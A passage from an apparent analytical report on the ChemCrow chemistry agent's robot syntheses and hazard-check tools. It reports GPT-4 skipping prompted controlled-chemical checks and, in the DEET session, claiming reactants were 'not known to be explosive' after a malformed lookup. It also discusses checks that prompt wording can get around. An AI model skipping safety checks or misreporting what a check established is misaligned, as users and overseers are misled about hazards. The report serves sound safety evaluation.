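Whoever prepared these materials could have noticed an unsuitable or dangerous combination, even without seeing the rest of the procedure.

The developers also had information about the laboratory's stock. For the chromophore, Bran and colleagues generated candidate molecules from "precursors available in the robotic facilities" and kept those with routes starting from substances in the laboratory. The renaming rule may have come from the same inventory.

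### What the mass measurements show

The only analytical result for each of the four products is a mass from LC-MS. The instrument charges each molecule, usually by attaching a proton, so the measured mass should be about 1 dalton higher than the mass of the molecule itself.

| Compound | Expected with a proton | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| DEET | 192.14 | 192.14 |
| Schreiner's catalyst | 501.03 | 501.02 |
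| Takemoto's catalyst | 414.14 | 413.14 |
| Ricci's catalyst | 421.08 | 421.08 |

Three of the values match, but the one for Takemoto's catalyst is the mass of the molecule without the proton, although the supplement labels it as the protonated form. A copying mistake is the most likely reason. Someone may have entered a calculated mass instead of the measured one, or the instrument's software may have already subtracted the proton. The same value appears in the preprint of May or June 2023, so nobody corrected it before publication. The mismatch makes the evidence for this product weaker than for the other three, even though its procedure fits the log best.

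A matching mass is good evidence that some of the expected product formed, especially when the starting materials lead so naturally to it. It does not show how much formed, because LC-MS can detect a small amount of product in a mixture that is mostly unreacted starting material.

This could matter for Schreiner's catalyst. Its aniline carries two groups that draw electrons away from the nitrogen and make it react slowly, and the robot stirred a dilute solution for only an hour. Heating to 60 °C would have helped, but the reaction may still have been far from complete. For DEET, the amine limits the yield because about half of it ends up in the salt. With 2.9 mmol of amine and no other base, the reaction could produce only about 280 mg, below the planned 500 mg.

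Bran and colleagues write that the four syntheses "yielded the anticipated compounds successfully". Apart from the problem with the Takemoto value, the measurements support this if it means that the compounds formed. But the supplement reports no yield or purity for any of the four syntheses, and it has no results from nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), which shows how the atoms in a molecule are connected.

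The supplement does not describe isolating any of the products. Samples of the three thioureas were taken directly from the reaction mixtures, and the DEET sample from the dichloromethane layer after extraction. This was enough to show that the robot could make the compounds, but a chemist would normally have to purify them before using them.

### The chromophore, made by hand

Bran and colleagues report a much fuller analysis of the chromophore. The supplement describes a two-step synthesis, with column chromatography after each step. For both products, it gives NMR spectra, masses to four decimal places and the time each took to pass through the LC-MS column. It gives no yields here either, but the second step used 60.1 mg of the first product, so the isolated yield of the first step was at least 24%.

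The chemists also departed from ChemCrow's plan. The plan in ur-whitelab's log was to join bromostyrene to an iodine-containing ester and then attach a third piece. The second step was unusable because it added only an unnamed substance, listed with the error message "'None' is not a valid placeholder", which ChemCrow repeated in its final answer.

In the laboratory, the chemists attached the third piece to bromostyrene before adding the ester. They also used a different solvent for the ester step and heated it for 4 hours instead of 24. Someone therefore worked out a usable procedure for a molecule ChemCrow had selected.

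## Hazard checks before launch

Platform validation checks only whether the robot can carry out a procedure, and the launch confirmation leaves the decision to whoever is running the program. ChemCrow has separate tools for recognising dangerous substances. In the two robot logs, GPT-4 used these tools only once, with an input that the tool probably could not interpret.

### The safety tools

Bran and colleagues describe three safety tools. The first, ControlledChemicalCheck, checks a molecule against lists of chemical weapons and the substances used to make them. The lists come from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the international ban, and the Australia Group, a set of countries that coordinate their export controls. If the molecule is on a list, the agent should stop immediately. If not, the tool scores the molecule's similarity to each listed one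 and warns if the highest score is above 0.35.

The score is the Tanimoto similarity. Software breaks each molecule down into small structural features and compares the two sets:

similarity = features in both molecules ÷ features in at least one of them

Two molecules that share 7 of the 20 distinct features between them would score 0.35. Bran and colleagues report in the supplement that the three molecules in the training data most similar to the new chromophore scored between 0.373 and 0.385. If the safety tool's scores are comparable, it would warn about fairly loose resemblances, which should produce more false alarms but fewer misses.

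One of the 2023 preprints describes an earlier version of this tool, ChemicalWeaponCheck. Bran and colleagues write that it took a CAS number, the registry number the Chemical Abstracts Service assigns to each substance, and they mention no similarity warning. The robot runs date from around the same time, so they may have used this simpler version.

ExplosiveCheck looks up a substance in PubChem, a public chemical database. It reports whether the substance is rated "Explosive" under the Globally Harmonized System (GHS), the United Nations scheme for classifying chemical hazards. The article lists common names, systematic names and CAS numbers as possible inputs, but not SMILES.

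SafetySummary gives a broader overview of a substance, including the risks to the person handling it and to the environment. A language model writes the summary from PubChem data. GPT-4 may fill gaps in the data with information from its training, but the summary must note that it has done so.

According to the article's discussion of risks, execution stops if ChemCrow judges a proposed reaction to be dangerous. But its safety tools look up individual substances, not reactions. The acid chloride and the amine in the DEET synthesis give off heat when mixed, which the explosives rating of either substance would not show.

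### Hard-coded and prompted checks

The program runs a hard-coded check regardless of what the language model writes. A prompted check runs only if the model follows a written instruction to use the tool, and the model may skip the check, supply the wrong input or misread the result.

In the 2023 preprint where they reported planning the four syntheses but not running them, Bran and colleagues wrote that ChemCrow follows "a set of hard-coded guidelines". In the article, they changed this to "a combination of hard-coded and prompted guidelines" and dropped the preprint's claim that they had designed the safety protocols to withstand prompt engineering, here meaning attempts to get around the protocols with clever wording. The article's description fits the logs better, since GPT-4 itself chose to call the explosives check.

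The article doesn't specify which guidelines are hard-coded. It describes ControlledChemicalCheck and ExplosiveCheck as automatic when a user requests a synthesis method, and ControlledChemicalCheck as also automatic when a user requests the execution of a synthesis. It doesn't describe SafetySummary as automatic. "Automatic" could mean that the program forces the check, or only that GPT-4 runs it without the user having to ask. The supplement's caption for the safety workflow says that the steps apply every time the agent receives a prompt, which fits either meaning.

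PromptHub's *Chem Crow Agent System Message*, a third-party copy of the open-source package's prompt, supports the second meaning. It instructs GPT-4 to begin with these checks:

| Request | What GPT-4 should check | What it should do if the answer is yes |
|---|---|---|
| Plan or execute a synthesis, modify a molecule or find a similar one | Is the molecule controlled, or very similar to a controlled one? | Stop with an error message |
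| Any question involving molecules | Are any of them controlled? | Include a warning in the answer |
| Plan a synthesis | Are any reactants or products explosive? | Include a warning in the answer |
| Execute a synthesis | Are any reactants or products explosive? | Ask the user for permission to continue |

The list ends with "Do not skip these steps", an instruction that would hardly be necessary if the program enforced them.

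Under the last rule, the user can allow a robot run even if an ingredient is explosive. GPT-4 would presumably use the Human tool to request permission, and ReactionExecute would later prompt the user to confirm the launch. The first prompt would be more informative because it would alert the user to a particular hazard, but less dependable because GPT-4 would have to run the check correctly and then call the Human tool. Leaving the choice to the user makes sense for a chemist with a good reason to handle such a substance, but it gives a non-expert little protection.

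The copy is weaker evidence than the developers' own file, and it is probably newer than the logs. Like the article, it refers to "controlled chemicals" and to similarity. In the nitroglycerin session, GPT-4 instead wrote of checking for "a chemical weapon", which matches the older tool's name. The permission rule may therefore not have existed when the robot made the four compounds. GPT-4 did not request this kind of permission in either robot log, but no check had reported an explosive that would call for it.

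### The nitroglycerin refusal

ur-whitelab also published a planning session in which the explosives check did its job. The user asked ChemCrow to plan a synthesis of nitroglycerin. GPT-4 converted the name to SMILES and decided to check the compound before planning anything. It gave the SMILES to ExplosiveCheck, which returned "Please input a valid CAS number." GPT-4 looked up the number and tried again, and this time the tool identified the compound as explosive. ChemCrow then declined to provide a plan. GPT-4 never called the planning tool, so the log contains no route or procedure.

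The error message helped GPT-4 correct its mistake by specifying the kind of input the tool needed. The refusal was stricter than PromptHub's copy of the prompt, which requires only a warning when a user asks for a plan. GPT-4 may have had different instructions in this session or may have been more cautious than its instructions required. In the supplement, Bran and colleagues report a similar outcome for a test task about a molecule similar to nitroglycerin.

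But this is a single example, and an easy one, because nitroglycerin is such a well-known explosive that GPT-4 might have refused without any tool. The notebook's three cells are numbered 1, 6 and 7, so someone ran cells four more times between loading the tools and entering this request. Those runs could have been other requests or earlier attempts at the same one.

GPT-4 also wrote that it would use ExplosiveCheck to find out whether nitroglycerin was an explosive or a chemical weapon, but that tool covers only explosives. GPT-4 did not call the tool for controlled chemicals.

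### The malformed DEET lookup

In the DEET session, GPT-4 obtained a plan and then wrote that it needed to check whether DEET or its reactants were explosive. Including the reactants was sensible, since starting materials can be more dangerous than the product. But GPT-4 put all three substances into one input:

`CCN(CC)C(=O)c1cccc(C)c1.3-methylbenzoyl chloride.diethylamine`

The first part is the SMILES of DEET, and the other two are ordinary names. In SMILES, a full stop separates one molecule from the next, so GPT-4 seems to have used this notation without converting the names. The whole string is not a valid SMILES, chemical name or CAS number, but the tool still returned "Molecule not known to be explosive."

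The tool rejected a correct SMILES for nitroglycerin but accepted this mixture. It may have classified the first input as SMILES and returned a request for a number instead, but treated the second as a name because it was not valid SMILES. PubChem would have had no substance under that name, so the tool would have given its usual answer when it found no explosive rating. The two notebooks also used different Python environments, so the tool may have changed between the sessions.

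"Not known to be explosive" could therefore mean that PubChem's record for the substance has no explosive rating, that the record has no hazard rating at all, or that the tool found no record. In the last case, the answer provides no evidence of safety. The tool probably found no record for DEET, unless it split the string into three separate lookups, and there is no sign in the log that it did.

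GPT-4 did not account for the problem. Its final answer stated that "the reactants and product are not known to be explosive", as if the lookup had succeeded for each one. The statement was harmless because DEET and its two starting materials are not explosives, but the lookup had not established this.

Even a successful lookup depends on the quality of the record. *Lies of Omission in Safety Data Sheets*, from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, warns that the standard safety documents for chemicals sometimes omit well-known hazards. It cites a December 2020 explosion in West Virginia that killed one person and seriously injured two. US investigators named an incomplete data sheet as a contributing cause. Database entries can have similar gaps.

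The tool could have avoided the ambiguity by accepting one substance at a time and returning a separate message when it found no record. Developers can also combine checks so that a model has fewer to call separately. OSU NLP Group's later *safety check* tool, for example, uses PubChem's safety data and compares the substance with a database of controlled chemicals in the same call.

### Checks missing from the robot logs

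The table compares the article's description of each tool with the two robot logs.

| Tool | When the article describes it as automatic | DEET log | Takemoto log |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlledChemicalCheck | Requests for a synthesis method or execution | no call | no call |
| ExplosiveCheck | Requests for a synthesis method | one call, with a malformed input | no call |
| SafetySummary | never | no call | no call |

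According to the article, the controlled-chemical check should have run in both sessions, but neither log shows it. The Takemoto log shows no hazard checks at all. The missing explosives check is easier to reconcile with the article, because the user asked ChemCrow to execute a synthesis rather than to provide a method.

GPT-4 could not have checked the starting materials for Takemoto's catalyst, because it had the target but no synthesis plan. The DEET session had a milder form of the same problem, since the launch tool requested a new procedure after GPT-4 had run its check. The two procedures very probably used the same ingredients, but for a more complicated target the second could include a substance that GPT-4 had not checked. A hard-coded check inside the launch tool, run after the last correction and before the tool asks whether to launch, would cover the ingredients the robot was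 going to use.

ChemCrow may already have had such a check. A tool can run a lookup silently and print a message only when it finds a match, so nothing would appear in the log for a harmless compound. The name converter, which both sessions used, would be a convenient place for this lookup. If so, the controlled-chemical check ran automatically, as Bran and colleagues write, but the logs don't show it.

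Some evidence suggests that the launch tool did not run a silent hazard check. The tool printed many of its steps, and the article's description of ReactionExecute mentions no such check. This evidence is not conclusive, because both the printed messages and the description could be incomplete.

The code for the name converter, planning tool and launch tool used in the runs would show whether a safety check was hard-coded. A log in which ChemCrow stopped at a listed substance without GPT-4 calling a safety tool would also be strong evidence of a hard-coded check. The nitroglycerin log doesn't provide that evidence, because GPT-4 called the explosives check itself.

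### Ordinary targets

DEET is a common consumer product, and the three thioureas are ordinary laboratory catalysts. The missing and malformed lookups apparently did no harm. Because none of the targets was dangerous, the successful syntheses did not test whether ChemCrow's hazard checks would keep a dangerous request from reaching the robot.

Bran and colleagues argue that ChemCrow did not yet need extensive safeguards, because its risks resemble those of using its open-source tools individually. They add that developers should consider such measures if new tools bring notable new risks. This argument is reasonable for a name converter or a literature search, but less convincing for ReactionExecute, which can start a physical synthesis on a proprietary robot. IBM's control over access limited that risk during the project, independently of ChemCrow's hazard checks.

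The developers could have tested the checks without handling anything dangerous. They could have temporarily added a harmless compound to the list of controlled chemicals, connected ChemCrow to IBM's simulator and asked it to make that compound. If the check worked, ChemCrow would have stopped before asking whether to launch the synthesis. ur-whitelab has published no log of such a test.
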